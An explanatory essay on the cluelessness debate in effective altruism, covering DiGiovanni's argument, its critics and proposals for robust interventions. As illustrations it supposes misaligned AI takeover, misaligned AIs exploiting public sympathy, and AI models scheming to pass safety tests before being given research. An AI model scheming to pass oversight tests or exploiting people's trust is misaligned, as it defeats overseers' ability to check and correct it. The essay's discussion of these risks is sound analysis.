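1. The normative premise. Anyone who prefers X to Y for the sake of everyone's good needs more than a rule of thumb that favours X. They must in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the possible consequences of both actions, would give X the higher expected value.
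2. The conceptual premise. If people understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no grounds for expecting the idealised self to put X above Y, below it or level with it. X and Y are then incomparable. People should not invent precise expected values for them, and should not always force themselves to make a best guess either.
3. The empirical premise. Everyone's understanding of any two actions' total consequences really is that coarse.

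It follows that nobody has good grounds for preferring any action to any other because of its consequences for everyone.

DiGiovanni borrows Clifton's picture of the idealised self as somebody who has exactly our evidence but reasons vastly better and can consider almost every possibility in full detail. He admits it is unclear what it means to "expect" something about this person's calculations.

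DiGiovanni thinks only very far-reaching moral aims lose their power to guide choices. A rule against dishonesty or the virtue of compassion can still guide them, so he does not conclude that nothing matters. For example, someone can visit a sick friend out of compassion without having a view about the distant future. He also says people are only probably clueless about every pair of actions at present, and finds it plausible that much more evidence and better theories would change this.

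If the argument fails, what someone should do depends on where it fails. Someone who rejects the normative premise because they think it is fine to leave out effects that nobody can weigh should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. Someone who rejects the conceptual premise has to make a best guess about the whole future, including all the strange considerations that most people prefer to ignore. Someone who accepts both premises but thinks that a few cautious steps can still be shown to be better, such as saving money until things are clearer, should take those steps instead of funding the usual projects.

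### How to build a range of expected values

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, explains how to evaluate an action when the possibilities are this vague:

1. List the hypotheses about the future that you can think of. Each one covers a huge number of possible worlds. "A misaligned superintelligent AI takes over" is an example.
2. Add a catch-all, which covers every possible world that your hypotheses leave out.
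3. Divide each hypothesis, and the catch-all, into finer versions. The misaligned AI might turn everything within its reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of the reachable universe. These are still only rough sketches.
4. Give each finer version a value, but allow many different weightings of the versions. One weighting might give the paperclips 0.8 and the sharing 0.2, while another reverses the two numbers.
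5. Calculate each action's expected value under every admissible weighting. One action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them.

The last step is the maximality rule again, with a representor that now includes different ways of filling in the details.

One of DiGiovanni's examples is a campaign for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious. The campaign might change public attitudes so that people stop mistreating these systems, or misaligned AIs might exploit the public's new sympathy to gain power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first outcome is worth +10 compared with not campaigning and the second is worth −5. If we give the outcomes weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the campaign is worth +7. If we reverse the weights, it is worth −2.

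| Possibility | Credence | Value of campaigning | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public ignores the campaign | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The campaign changes attitudes | 0.4 | −2 to +7 | −0.8 to +2.8 |
| Catch-all | 0.1 | −15 to +20 | −1.5 to +2 |
| Total | 1 | | −2.3 to +4.8 |

The campaign is better than doing nothing under some weightings and worse under others, so the two are incomparable. Either source of vagueness would be enough to make them incomparable. Without the catch-all, the attitudes alone give a range from −0.8 to +2.8. If the two versions of changed attitudes each had a weight of exactly one half, that row would contribute +1, but the total would still range from −0.5 to +3 because of the catch-all.

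DiGiovanni argues that the campaigner can't keep dividing the possibilities until each one is clear, because the number of categories grows too fast. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future already produce 1,024 categories, and each is still vague. Suppose nobody can easily tell which AI systems feel anything, most people want strict control over AIs unless they come to see the AIs as persons, and misaligned AIs cooperate more with people who treat them well. This is a fairly specific description of the future, but it is still hard to say whether the campaign would do good in it without knowing, for example, how much more the AIs would cooperate.

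This argument depends on how wide the ranges are. If changed attitudes were worth at least +1 and the catch-all at worst −3, the campaign's lowest expected value would be +0.1, so it would beat doing nothing. Greaves and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, think something like this is true of work on AI risk. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they doubt that any reasonable representor includes a function on which $100 of such work saves only 0.001 lives in expectation. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how often such work could backfire, and he supports this with a separate model of AI safety work.

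There is no formula for deciding which weightings to admit. In a public question session about the argument (Tremlett and DiGiovanni 2026, *AMA*), somebody posting on behalf of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, asked for the standard. One could admit every weighting that the evidence does not rule out, or only those that some positive reason supports. DiGiovanni chose neither, and said he would try to set credences as anybody else does and include all neighbouring weightings wherever picking one over the others seemed arbitrary. That is reasonable, but it makes the width of the range depend on a person's sense of what is arbitrary. Two careful people could disagree, and one might be able to compare actions that the other cannot.

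In the funder's list, project C (security work) was better than doing nothing on every function and project D (handing research over to AI models) was not, but neither was better than the other on every function. DiGiovanni concludes that under this rule, an action can be robustly positive and still give nobody a reason to choose it over one that isn't. He adds that this could undermine the case for further research. If more research only leads you to choose an action like C instead of D, it has not led to a better choice by this rule.

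### Why it matters which considerations people have noticed

Suppose the campaigner had never thought about misaligned AIs exploiting sympathy until a colleague mentioned it. She should lower her estimate of the campaign's value somewhat. But she also has to decide how the discovery should change her expectations about the considerations she still hasn't thought of. To do this with Bayes' rule, she would need to know how likely she was to come across this objection if those considerations were mostly bad for the campaign, and how likely if they were mostly good. It is very hard to see where she would get those probabilities.

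She could manage without them if considerations came to people at random, like balls drawn from an urn, because seven favourable ones out of ten would then suggest that most are favourable. But people who like to act may more easily think of reasons for acting, and anxious people may more easily think of what could go wrong. What people think of also depends on what their friends talk about and which books they happen to read. If favourable considerations are three times as easy to notice, a list with seven in favour and three against suggests that only about 44% of all considerations are favourable. If unfavourable ones are three times as easy to notice, the same list suggests about 88%. The campaigner doesn't know which bias she has, or how strong it is.

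DiGiovanni also argues that effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that changed whether a project seemed good or bad, so they should expect to discover more. When Ben West asked for the clearest example in the question session, DiGiovanni suggested campaigns to get people to eat less beef. Many people who cared about animals thought these campaigns were clearly good until they realised that diners might switch to chicken, and it takes far more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat.

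West was not persuaded. He remembered reading about the problem with beef in a 2007 post, perhaps before he had heard of effective altruism, and he had known for years that warnings about dangerous AI might attract people to build it. In his experience, effective altruists now discuss more precise versions of what they discussed in 2016. He thought they had learned a lot about how much each consideration matters, but had added few that nobody expected. DiGiovanni replied that people had known about these dangers only in outline and had given them too little weight because they had not seen exactly how the damage would happen.

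If coarse knowledge counts as unawareness, West's examples support DiGiovanni, but they support a milder lesson than Greaves and MacAskill's medieval example. In that example, people who wanted to improve the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity by force because the benefits of science had not occurred to them. West's lesson is milder because somebody who underestimates a danger they know about can look into it, while the medieval reformers would not have known where to look.

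### Do unknown effects cancel out?

MacAskill answers the worry that our actions will change who is born over the coming thousands of years much as Greaves did in the case of the old lady. He argues that the chances of unforeseen harm and unforeseen good cancel out. If the same were true of the whole catch-all, its row in the table would be zero.

DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance. Suppose the campaigner starts by treating them as balanced and then learns about the exploited sympathy. The remaining unknowns might now look worse, because problems often come together, or better, because one problem is no longer among them. Unlike Greaves's two stories about the dictator, these two reasons are not symmetrical, so it would be a strange coincidence if they were equally strong.

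Robi Rahman, a commenter, thought this was good news, because if discoveries show which way the estimates are biased, people can correct them and keep using them. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions, and that nobody knows what the overall correction should be.

DiGiovanni's reply has a gap, because a balance that a discovery will upset tomorrow can still be the right estimate today. Before a fair coin lands, a credence of one half in heads is correct, even though either result will soon make it wrong. The better version of his argument is that people have already made many such discoveries, which must have upset any balance long ago.

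Michael Dickens, an entrant on the judges' shortlist published by Aldred and Tremlett, defends the idea of cancelling out with an example about two piles of weights that he can't see. Their owner, Alice, is right-handed, so the right pile might be bigger, but she reads from left to right, so the left pile might be. Dickens would be surprised if the piles weighed exactly the same, yet he thinks it reasonable to expect no difference on average. If Alice showed him a pebble from the left pile, he would think that pile slightly more likely to be heavier, because a random object is more likely to come from the bigger pile.

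A commenter objected that the pebble is much better evidence than anything Dickens had before, so it proves little. A fairer test would be a breeze that blows a little dust from one pile to the other. If Dickens thinks the earlier reasons cancel out, the dust should be enough to decide his bet. This sounds odd but seems reasonable, since somebody who must bet on one of the piles at even odds, and has only two weak reasons that point in opposite directions, may as well go with the dust. The case is less clear for the campaign, where the opposing reasons are strong.

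The questioner who posted for Claude raised a similar case from the philosopher James Joyce. An urn holds coins with one black side and one grey side, and for every coin biased towards grey there is another equally biased towards black. You draw a coin and toss it, knowing nothing about its bias, but your credence in grey should surely be exactly one half. DiGiovanni agrees about the coin but thinks the catch-all is different, because the arguments about biased sampling are reasons to expect it to be lopsided, even for someone who can't name anything in it.

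The questioner then asked how much imprecision those arguments can justify, which seems to be the right question. Sampling bias might make the catch-all's contribution very uncertain or only slightly uncertain. The campaign is incomparable with doing nothing only if this uncertainty is larger than the benefit the campaigner can already see, and the existence of the bias does not establish that it is.

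### Best guesses, sandwiches and mathematicians

Critics who admire successful forecasters need only claim that some people's guesses about the far future are slightly better than chance, because even a slightly reliable guide is worth following when there is no other.

DiGiovanni argues that a hunch in favour of the campaign has to be weighed together with other considerations, including explicit models that point both ways and the possibility that the hunch comes from something besides the truth. If someone says that their sense of how to weigh all this is also better than chance, he raises the same doubt about that. He is also unpersuaded by the claim that precise guesses lead to better decisions in practice. Checking this would require averaging the results over many decisions, and deciding how much weight each kind of decision gets takes a precise probability distribution. The check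 would therefore assume what the critics set out to defend.

Dickens argues that DiGiovanni's standard would rule out eating a sandwich. The sandwich might be deadly because of some danger nobody has thought of, and nobody can put a limit on such dangers, yet people still eat sandwiches. DiGiovanni replies that people understand how sandwiches work and have safely eaten a great many of them. Dickens answers that the unknown danger lies outside that understanding by definition, and that relying on past experience with sandwiches requires a leap of faith. Forecasters make a bigger leap when they predict next year's politics, and altruists make an even bigger one. Dickens sees no point on this scale at which guessing should stop.

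DiGiovanni can accept the scale, because his argument works even if the far future differs only in degree. It just has to be so much harder to assess that the answer depends on arbitrary choices about the details. No sensible way of filling in the details makes the sandwich deadly, but changing one pair of weights in the table was enough to turn the campaign from good to bad.

Dickens's better example is mathematics. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anybody can prove it, without being able to fully explain how, so people can have good reasons that they can't state. But mathematicians eventually find out whether they were right, and so learn how far to trust the feeling. Somebody with a strong feeling about a campaign's effects on the next million years will never find out. Dickens is right that a guess need not be arbitrary just because nobody can justify it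 formally, but he would still need some evidence that guesses about this subject have ever been accurate.

### Obvious comparisons and hard questions

Other critics think that some comparisons are so obvious that any argument against them must contain a mistake. Mogensen is inclined to say this of his own argument about nets and wishes. He says that he can't immediately refute it, but that it is an argument "for a conclusion that we should nonetheless reject".

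DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, compares this to a man who plays a casino game whose rules he doesn't understand. Because it feels obvious to him that he should play, he concludes that the odds must be in his favour. Calling an action right means that there are good reasons for it, and DiGiovanni thinks that these reasons must justify it. A strong feeling can be evidence of reasons that nobody has yet put into words, but it is weak evidence where people get little feedback on whether such feelings are right.

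The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, thinks the premises deserve suspicion. He would rather reject one of them than give up the belief that starting a nuclear war would be worse for the world. Someone who finds each premise plausible might do the same. If they give each of the three a credence of 0.8 and treat them as independent, their credence in all three together is only about 0.51.

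A commenter asked Chappell why anyone should trust him over an imagined "Anti-Richard", who is just as sure that a nuclear war would be good in the long run because the survivors would build a more careful civilisation. Chappell answered that one can ask this about any belief, including the belief that the future will resemble the past, and that people ultimately have to judge which claim is more credible. The commenter replied that some judgements have more reliable origins. Nearly everyone agrees that jumping off a cliff is deadly, because people who thought otherwise were less likely to leave descendants. No similar process has trained anyone to judge what a nuclear war would do to the universe over the next billion years.

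The example is also less damaging to DiGiovanni's argument than it looks. Nearly every moral outlook forbids starting a nuclear war simply because it would kill enormous numbers of people, and his conclusion doesn't undermine any of those outlooks. Much of the certainty people feel about nuclear war may come from them rather than from any estimate of its total consequences.

Chappell is also often deeply unsure what would be best, but he regards this as ordinary difficulty that more investigation might overcome. He says cluelessness in the philosophical sense requires the much stronger claim that nobody could realistically reach a reasonable view, however carefully they looked. He thinks it is far too early to say that.

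This is a good warning, but it does not quite fit DiGiovanni's view. West asked him whether the obstacle was a missing theory, the impossibility of testing such a theory, or considerations that no theory could account for. DiGiovanni thought it was mostly the missing theory, though he was open to the other two. He told another participant that people are probably getting slightly better at predicting long-term outcomes. So he agrees with Chappell that the question is not hopeless in principle. In the meantime, Chappell would act on a tentative judgement, whereas DiGiovanni would suspend judgement and look for other reasons to act.

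Chappell's objection to the normative premise uses an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose you can't rank a holiday in the Alps against one at the beach, and an extra $20 with either would not help you decide. Two closed bags each contain one of the tickets, you have no idea which ticket is where, and the right-hand bag also contains $20. Surely you should take the right-hand bag. Yet you know that if you could see the tickets, you would have no preference between the bags. So it can be rational to prefer an option that you would not prefer if you knew more.

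That seems correct, but DiGiovanni's idealised self has the same evidence as you and just reasons better. It doesn't know where the tickets are either, so it would also take the bag with the $20. The example therefore doesn't refute his premise.

Finally, Chappell suggests that actions which do visible good in the short run are more likely to do good than harm in the long run. Saving lives and giving people more control over their lives would then be a sensible default. A commenter pointed out that Chappell presumably doesn't apply this everywhere, since humans currently do vast visible harm to farmed animals and he doesn't conclude that the world would be better without humans. The suggestion still gives some reason to expect the unknown effects of such actions to be good on balance. But that reason has to be weighed against others, and the suggestion doesn't establish how much more likely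 good is than harm.

### How coarse is too coarse?

If people can compare sandwiches but not the effects of grants on the whole future, there must be a line between the comparisons they can make and those they can't. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Jim Buhler (2026) explores this in a short story about a train that starts at very easy choices and ends in a country where people's views about doing good are no better justified than the opposite views. Passengers have to get off before the border, but nobody knows where it is.

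At the first station, you choose whether to press a button that is certain to make humanity vanish. If that would be bad, not pressing it is clearly better, so DiGiovanni's conclusion can't hold in every imaginable situation. At the next station, you can stop a superintelligent AI that is trying to kill everyone. The case for stopping it is slightly less clear, because a failed attack might make the survivors much more careful. Buhler compares stopping the AI to putting out every small forest fire, which can make later fires worse. The attackers are less capable at each later station, so people are more likely to survive an attack, and this possibility matters more. Eventually the train reaches choices that real people face, such as whether to try to persuade the United States government to take nuclear risks more seriously. Doing so might also make the government more suspicious of Russia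 and quicker to retaliate.

The most experienced passenger gets off well before the first realistic station, though she admits she can't say exactly where the border is. One commenter thought the early stations were unfair because they stipulate the long-run effects, as with the button that is certain to end humanity. The commenter argued that the difficulties would return if the button only had a label saying it would end humanity. Buhler pointed to the station with the AI that might fail, where stopping it still seems right even though nobody knows the outcome.

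A vague border is a weak objection by itself, since some men are bald even though nobody knows how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. A more serious problem for DiGiovanni is that his empirical premise covers *every* pair of real actions. He counts understanding as too coarse when the comparison depends on arbitrary ways of filling in the details, but someone has to apply this test to each pair. If even one comparison did not depend on such choices, the premise as he states it would be false. Helping the old lady across the road, compared with not helping her, might be such a case if Greaves is right that the unforeseeable effects balance exactly and Yim is wrong. That exception would do little to help a funder compare grants.

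### The competition

Almost all of these exchanges took place around the essay competition of August 2026, which drew 76 entries. Thornley won the first prize of $2,500. Vinding shared second place with a writer using the name Impartial Partially, who defended a way of setting aside effects that nobody can weigh. The competition also offered an "outlier prize" of up to $50,000 for an original solution to cluelessness or a decisive objection to DiGiovanni's argument. The judges did not award it, and Aldred and Tremlett have left it open to later entries.

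A reader questioned the choice of DiGiovanni as one of the three judges, alongside Clifton, who had worked with him on related ideas. The organisers replied that they had tried to recruit other experts and that Mogensen, the third judge, had taken no part in writing the essays being criticised. Few people were better able than DiGiovanni to spot objections he had already answered. But a philosopher who has spent years on an argument is unlikely to be the first to see its flaws, and entrants had only about two months.

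The result is therefore some evidence that the argument has no quick refutation, but much weaker evidence that it is sound. Mogensen likewise could find no mistake in the argument about nets and wishes, but was still inclined to think there was one.

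## Proposals for actions that are good in almost any future

Long before DiGiovanni wrote his essays, effective altruists were looking for actions that would still be good after they learned how much they had overlooked. Many of the best-known proposals date from 2013 and 2014. The defenders of each proposal expect a certain kind of action to beat the alternatives even when people are unaware of most of what matters. DiGiovanni therefore treats the proposals as possible refutations of his empirical premise, but he thinks none of them succeeds.

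### What would have worked in 1800

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, used to think that the unknown effects of safer seat belts cancel out, so that only the lives saved count. In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013), he has his older self argue with his younger one. The people saved eat meat, and a person eats over a thousand chickens in a lifetime, so perhaps the belts do harm. But safer cars also mean more driving and more car parks, and paving over land prevents many wild animals from living short and painful lives. More driving also warms the climate, which could make politics less stable for a long time. At each step the younger Tomasik assumes that the effects not yet mentioned cancel out, and each new effect reverses his verdict.

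Tomasik responds to cluelessness by looking for things to promote that help in a wide range of scenarios. He imagines an effective altruist in 1800 who knows almost nothing of modern economics, biology or computing. This person would almost certainly have been wrong about which specific issue would matter most centuries later, but might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection and institutions that benefit everyone would be useful. Tomasik thinks these may still be among the best things to promote.

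In a similar example from his doctoral thesis, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) imagines someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants people in the future to have fast long-distance communication. Drafting telephone designs would be pointless, but this person could help by teaching or by resisting political and religious threats to science. The example works because later generations will want the telephone, will be far better at inventing it, and can't get much direct help from anyone in 1500. Beckstead calls efforts like teaching and defending science broad, as opposed to targeted. He compared the two approaches in a talk that year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, without settling on either.

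The method leaves room for disagreement about which goals qualify. According to Tomasik, Beckstead's talk proposed four broad goals: better coordination, capability, motives and information. Tomasik accepts coordination and motives but is less sure about capability and information, because they speed up dangerous technologies along with the safeguards. Beckstead replies that economic growth tends to make societies more tolerant and cooperative. Tomasik agrees, but says the question is whether these improvements outpace the dangers.

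DiGiovanni accepts that past success is some evidence, but thinks it is weak. The results of promoting peace over the past two centuries on Earth depended on fairly familiar things such as trade, war and human needs, while the results over the whole future might depend on what superintelligent AIs do in space. The record also looks worse if farmed animals count, since stable and peaceful societies built the factory farms. How good the record looks also depends on the goal, since modern philosophy did well for human welfare but very badly by the standards of someone in 1800 who wanted above all to save souls.

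Tomasik also benefits from hindsight, because he already knows how the two centuries went when he chooses what his altruist "might have guessed". A fairer test would count how often reformers in 1800 were right about what would help.

Even if weak evidence is better than none, DiGiovanni treats it like the cheaper office for project A, as a bonus too small to settle anything. But Tomasik's case can also rest on a reason to expect the record to continue, which is that wiser and more cooperative people are better at noticing and correcting mistakes.

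### Simple arguments and rules of thumb

Christiano (2013), in *Beware brittle arguments*, offers a way to stop the verdict on seat belts from reversing so often. The argument that economic growth improves people's lives is short, while the argument that growth is bad overall because people will eat more meat needs several uncertain claims to all be true. If there are four, each with a probability of 0.7, the probability that all are true is only about 0.24. Christiano adds that good developments tend to encourage one another, so the effect of any one of them is closer to their average effect than a story about its particular drawbacks would suggest.

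DiGiovanni agrees that long chains are less likely to hold, but there are also far more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every effect has three further effects, each half as likely as the effect that caused it and just as large. The combined weight of the effects at each step is then 1.5 times that of the step before, and at the fifth step it is about 7.6 times what it was at the start.

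Whether this matters depends on whether the effects tend to lean the same way. If each effect is independently as likely to be good as bad, the typical size of the total shrinks by about 13% with each step, because it grows only with the square root of the number of effects. Christiano would then be right to concentrate on the short arguments. If the distant effects lean the same way, they outweigh everything else, and DiGiovanni objects that nobody knows enough to rule this out.

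Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) give a more modest defence of rules of thumb in *Heuristics for clueless agents*. They try to explain how ordinary people can avoid both paralysis and endless deliberation when even mundane choices may affect the distant future. They distinguish the quality of a choice from the quality of the procedure that produced it. On their view, using a simple procedure that ignores most long-term effects can be rational even for someone who cannot show that its results are best.

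Part of Thorstad and Mogensen's case for heuristics comes from statistics. A complicated formula fitted to a few data points tends to fit the noise, so a simpler one often predicts better. In *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, DiGiovanni replies that this doesn't help when the problem is a missing factor rather than noise, because simplicity doesn't improve a formula that omits what matters most. That seems right about choosing causes, but it doesn't refute most of Thorstad and Mogensen's claim, since someone deciding whether to cycle to work needs a sensible procedure and doesn't need to know how the trip will affect the next million years.

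Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, proposed cluster thinking, in which people consult several models of the world rather than following one long calculation, and limit the influence of any model that is likely to be missing something important. Suppose a detailed forecast of the far future values a project at +1,000,000, while common-sense morality and the record of similar projects each put it at −10. The average is about +333,000, which favors the project. But if the forecast can't count for more than either of the others, however large its estimate, the project is rejected because two of the three estimates are negative.

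DiGiovanni objects that this moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to say which action is better according to the most trustworthy model. Karnofsky could reply with his observation that obeying common-sense morality often has unexpectedly good results, and violating it unexpectedly bad ones. For example, people who lie for a good cause often damage it more than anyone planned for when they are found out. This evidence is at least relevant, because it concerns unforeseen effects, but it covers only effects that people lived to see. Cluster thinking protects well against basing a decision on one speculative estimate, but it helps less when every model leaves it unclear whether an action does more good than harm.

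### Preventing damage that lasts

Gwern Branwen, another writer who prefers broad approaches, imagines someone in England in 1500 who wants to save humanity and so spends his life studying the Devil. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks such comparisons may mislead. According to the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, his view is that most of today's extinction risk comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, so targeted work can now achieve much more than it could in 1500. He adds that broad projects already receive tens of thousands of times more money than targeted ones.

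The targeted projects that he and others favour try to prevent lock-in, an event that fixes the course of the future for a very long time. Extinction is the clearest example, and a permanent takeover by AI is another. Greaves and MacAskill defend this approach, and so does the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who takes seriously the objection that forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. Someone who prevents a lock-in needs to forecast only the next few decades, because the result then lasts by itself. Tarsney asks how likely it is, in any given year, that some outside event will wipe out the difference the action made. If the chance is one in a thousand each year, the difference lasts a thousand years on average, and if it is one in a million, a million years.

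DiGiovanni regards this as one of the best approaches in theory. One of his objections is that outcomes such as "benevolent humans settle space" and "AI settles space after taking power from humans" are too coarse to rank. Other civilisations might also use whatever humans leave. Beckstead considered this possibility in his thesis and dismissed it because he saw no reason to believe aliens were nearby.

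DiGiovanni's other objection applies even if the ranking is clear. Suppose a project moves 10 percentage points of probability from a future that AI controls to one that benevolent humans control, but also moves 1 point from the AI future to one that malevolent people control. The change in expected value is

0.10 × (gain from the benevolent future) − 0.01 × (loss from the malevolent one).

With invented ranges of 10 to 100 for the gain and 50 to 500 for the loss, the total runs from −4 to +9.5. The project is therefore incomparable with doing nothing, even though it is ten times as likely to help as to harm.

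But in this example, the project does harm only if the loss is more than ten times the gain, so someone who thinks no reasonable estimate goes that high can fund it. DiGiovanni would say that the 10 and the 1 are also uncertain, particularly when a project tries to influence AI, a technology nobody has steered before. They look less uncertain for a project like deflecting an asteroid, where fewer people have to react as the planners expect.

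That would not justify the whole approach. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments support only a minimal claim about improving the far future. These arguments do not establish that there are many ways to improve it, or that concern for it should decide nearly every choice. Even if asteroid defence is good under all reasonable probabilities, knowing this does not help a funder who has already paid for it choose the next grant.

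### Leaving hard questions to people who know more

Tomasik compares altruists today with Socrates trying to find out whether the Higgs boson exists. Socrates had no chance of answering the question, but he could have encouraged more people to think. Many proposals follow this pattern of building up resources, knowledge or influence now and letting better-informed people decide how to use them.

Those people might discover crucial considerations. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, defines these as ideas or arguments that would call for a major change of direction, not just a small adjustment, if people took them into account. Bostrom's partial remedies include avoiding hasty irreversible steps, spending more on analysis, and making society better at deliberating.

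Tomasik asked whether we can say anything about such considerations in advance. In his example, a boy called Andrew sees needles at a blood drive and decides not to give blood. Tomasik scores this reason against giving as −1. Andrew then learns that donated blood saves lives (+3). He becomes a deep ecologist and decides that prolonging lives in rich countries does too much damage to nature (−5). After reading Peter Singer, he also counts the individual wild animals that people kill (−2). Then he learns how much wild animals suffer even when humans leave them alone, and that human activity seems to reduce their numbers (+10). Finally, he notices that giving blood takes time (−1). His running total goes from −1 to 2, −3, −5, 5 and 4, so he changes his mind about giving blood three times.

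The five discoveries average +1, with a standard error of 2.6, so Andrew can infer almost nothing from them about the sixth. He could infer more from a hundred if they all came from the same unchanging distribution. Tomasik doubts that they would, since later discoveries may have to be bigger to overturn several earlier ones. Magnus Vinding told Tomasik that nearly all of a person's values might also change, in ways that depend on one another. Andrew would probably do better to find out what the next consideration is than to guess its average.

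In *Doing good while clueless*, Griffes compares humanity to the crew of a spacecraft looking for a place to settle without a complete map. The crew should improve their ability to steer, which includes knowing what they want, agreeing with each other and seeing obstacles early. Griffes recommends pursuing many different projects at once, as long as each is reversible, and would fund global health only where it improves steering. Tomasik is wary of improving ability alone, because future beings will probably be intelligent but may not share today's values.

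Greaves and MacAskill add that a donor who can't find any project worth funding now can pay for research into what would help the far future most, or save the money until somebody finds a good opportunity. Saving is already common. MacAskill, in *When should an effective altruist donate*, notes that Good Ventures, a foundation trying to spend its capital quickly, was still saving most of its wealth.

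A commenter on Griffes's post asked how people could know that something would make their successors wiser if a crucial consideration might later show that it did the opposite. The commenter also asked whether people need some clues before they can get more.

### What it is worth to wait

Waiting can be valuable even to someone who has only a range of probabilities. Take project D, the plan to hand much of safety research over to AI models. Suppose the funder can either approve it now or spend a year on tests and approve it only if the models pass. The delay reduces the value of the outcome by 0.5 either way.

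| Plan | Payoff if models scheme | Payoff if they do not | Expected value | Range for p from 0.1 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund D now | −10 | 9 | 9 − 19p | −2.4 to 7.1 |
| Wait, with a perfect test | −0.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 − 9p | 3.1 to 7.6 |
| Wait, with a test that catches half of all scheming | −5.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 − 14p | 0.1 to 7.1 |

With a perfect test, waiting is better than funding D now by 10p − 0.5. This is positive for every p in the range, so maximality rules out funding D now. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open, and here the funder gets it without settling on a single value for p.

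The ranges in the first two rows overlap, but that does not make the plans incomparable, as Thornley stressed in *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (Tremlett 2026), a discussion thread that accompanied the competition. Under maximality, the comparison depends on how the *difference* between the plans varies. This helps the case for patient strategies, because waiting and acting share most of their uncertainties.

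But the benefit depends on how much scheming the test catches. If it catches only half, the two plans are equally good when p is 0.1, and if it catches less, they are incomparable. This is a real limitation because scheming models would try to pass the test.

Waiting must also have few side effects. If the delay changed the rest of the future by anything from −1 to +1, waiting would no longer be better on every function, because the guaranteed advantage was only 0.5. For example, a careless rival might hand its research over during that year, or the funder's caution might persuade the rival to wait too. *How to make the future better* suggests postponing the large-scale settlement of space to keep options open. That could prevent an irreversible land grab, but would also give an advantage to any country that ignored the agreement.

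### When learning makes a range wider

A funder who waits for information might expect the range of probabilities to get narrower. It can get wider instead, which philosophers call dilation.

Suppose your credences that an AI model schemes run from 0.1 to 0.6, and a colleague knows whether it does. She tosses a fair coin where you can't see it, so your credence in heads is exactly 0.5. She then tells you truthfully that the coin landed heads if the model schemes and tails if it doesn't. Your credence in heads must now equal your credence in scheming, so it runs from 0.1 to 0.6. If she had told you the reverse, it would run from 0.4 to 0.9. Either way, your credence about the coin is no longer precise, and you have learned nothing about the model.

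This can change what you do. Before she speaks, a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $8 on tails has an expected value of $1 on every probability function in your set. Afterwards, its expected value ranges from −$6.20 to +$2.80 or from −$0.80 to +$8.20, depending on what she says, so maximality no longer requires you to take it. If you judge options by their lowest expected value, you will refuse the bet whatever she says, so you would do better to pay her a few cents beforehand to say nothing.

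Research can have the same effect when it connects a question people thought they had answered with one they can't answer. Similarly, a donor who was sure that bed nets do good may become less sure after reading about population growth. But the nets were going to affect the population anyway, so the donor's earlier confidence came from overlooking that effect. Because of dilation, research may not make choices easier, but that is a poor reason to avoid it, especially for people who can commit themselves in advance. Someone who decides beforehand to take the bet whatever the colleague says still has an expected gain of $1 on every function.

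### Gaining influence or quietly saving

DiGiovanni divides capacity-building into two groups by how large a footprint it leaves. The high-footprint group includes building a movement, spreading values and gaining influence over how companies or governments develop AI. The argument for these activities is that powerful people usually get more of what they want, so the future should go better by your values if more of them share your goals.

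He doubts that this is precise enough to guide anyone. "Power" could mean access to advanced AI, influence over an army, or ideas that spread easily, and an action that increases one of these may reduce another. For example, helping the United States win a race to build AI might strengthen liberal democracy but also make it more likely that the winning system is misaligned. Building a movement also carries the danger West mentioned, that warnings about AI draw people into building it. The movement could try to hedge by giving its successors the means to repair any damage it does, an idea DiGiovanni credits to Michael St Jules. This works only if the damage is reversible and the successors still share the movement's values.

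The low-footprint actions are saving money, making a few careful contacts, and doing research that one shares selectively. They seem safer because they give rivals and the public little to react to. DiGiovanni accepts that they may well help successors find better projects, but he doesn't think this settles whether they are good overall. For example, other people might copy someone who saves, and so fail to pay for an urgent project that would have done a great deal of good. Someone who studies robust interventions instead of virtue ethics might become attached to a bad intervention and carry it out.

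K. Kirdan, a participant in Tremlett's thread, thinks such stories are too weak to undermine the general case for learning. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more knowledge and resources, and Kirdan sees no clear reason why helping everyone should be an exception. Kirdan suggests comparing study with another activity that affects the world equally little, such as resting. In most areas of life, people can find a mixture of study, food and sleep that works better than sleep alone, and it is unclear why altruists could not do the same. Kirdan concedes that dilation complicates the matter and that knowledge is never really free.

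DiGiovanni is not persuaded. In the same thread, St Jules asked him whether he had ever done anything that he should have preferred on impartial grounds, even just thinking a bit more about what could go wrong, and he said he thought not. He makes an exception for Thornley's imaginary case in which you and a puppy are in a sealed box that will certainly implode in ten seconds. He thinks he could say that not kicking the puppy is better in that case, because nothing that happens in the box affects anything outside.

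Private study has much smaller side effects than a public campaign, but the direct benefits of an hour's reading are tiny too, and what matters is how the two compare. The larger benefits come only when people act on what they have learned or spend what they have saved, and those actions have side effects as large as anyone else's. Studying and saving therefore postpone much of the difficulty of weighing side effects, which is worthwhile if people will be better at it later. Vinding, in *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, grants that the uncertainty is enormous but points out that complete cluelessness is a much stronger claim. It would be strange if no amount of study could be expected to help, but neither side has shown how much would be enough.

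### Simulated clueless agents

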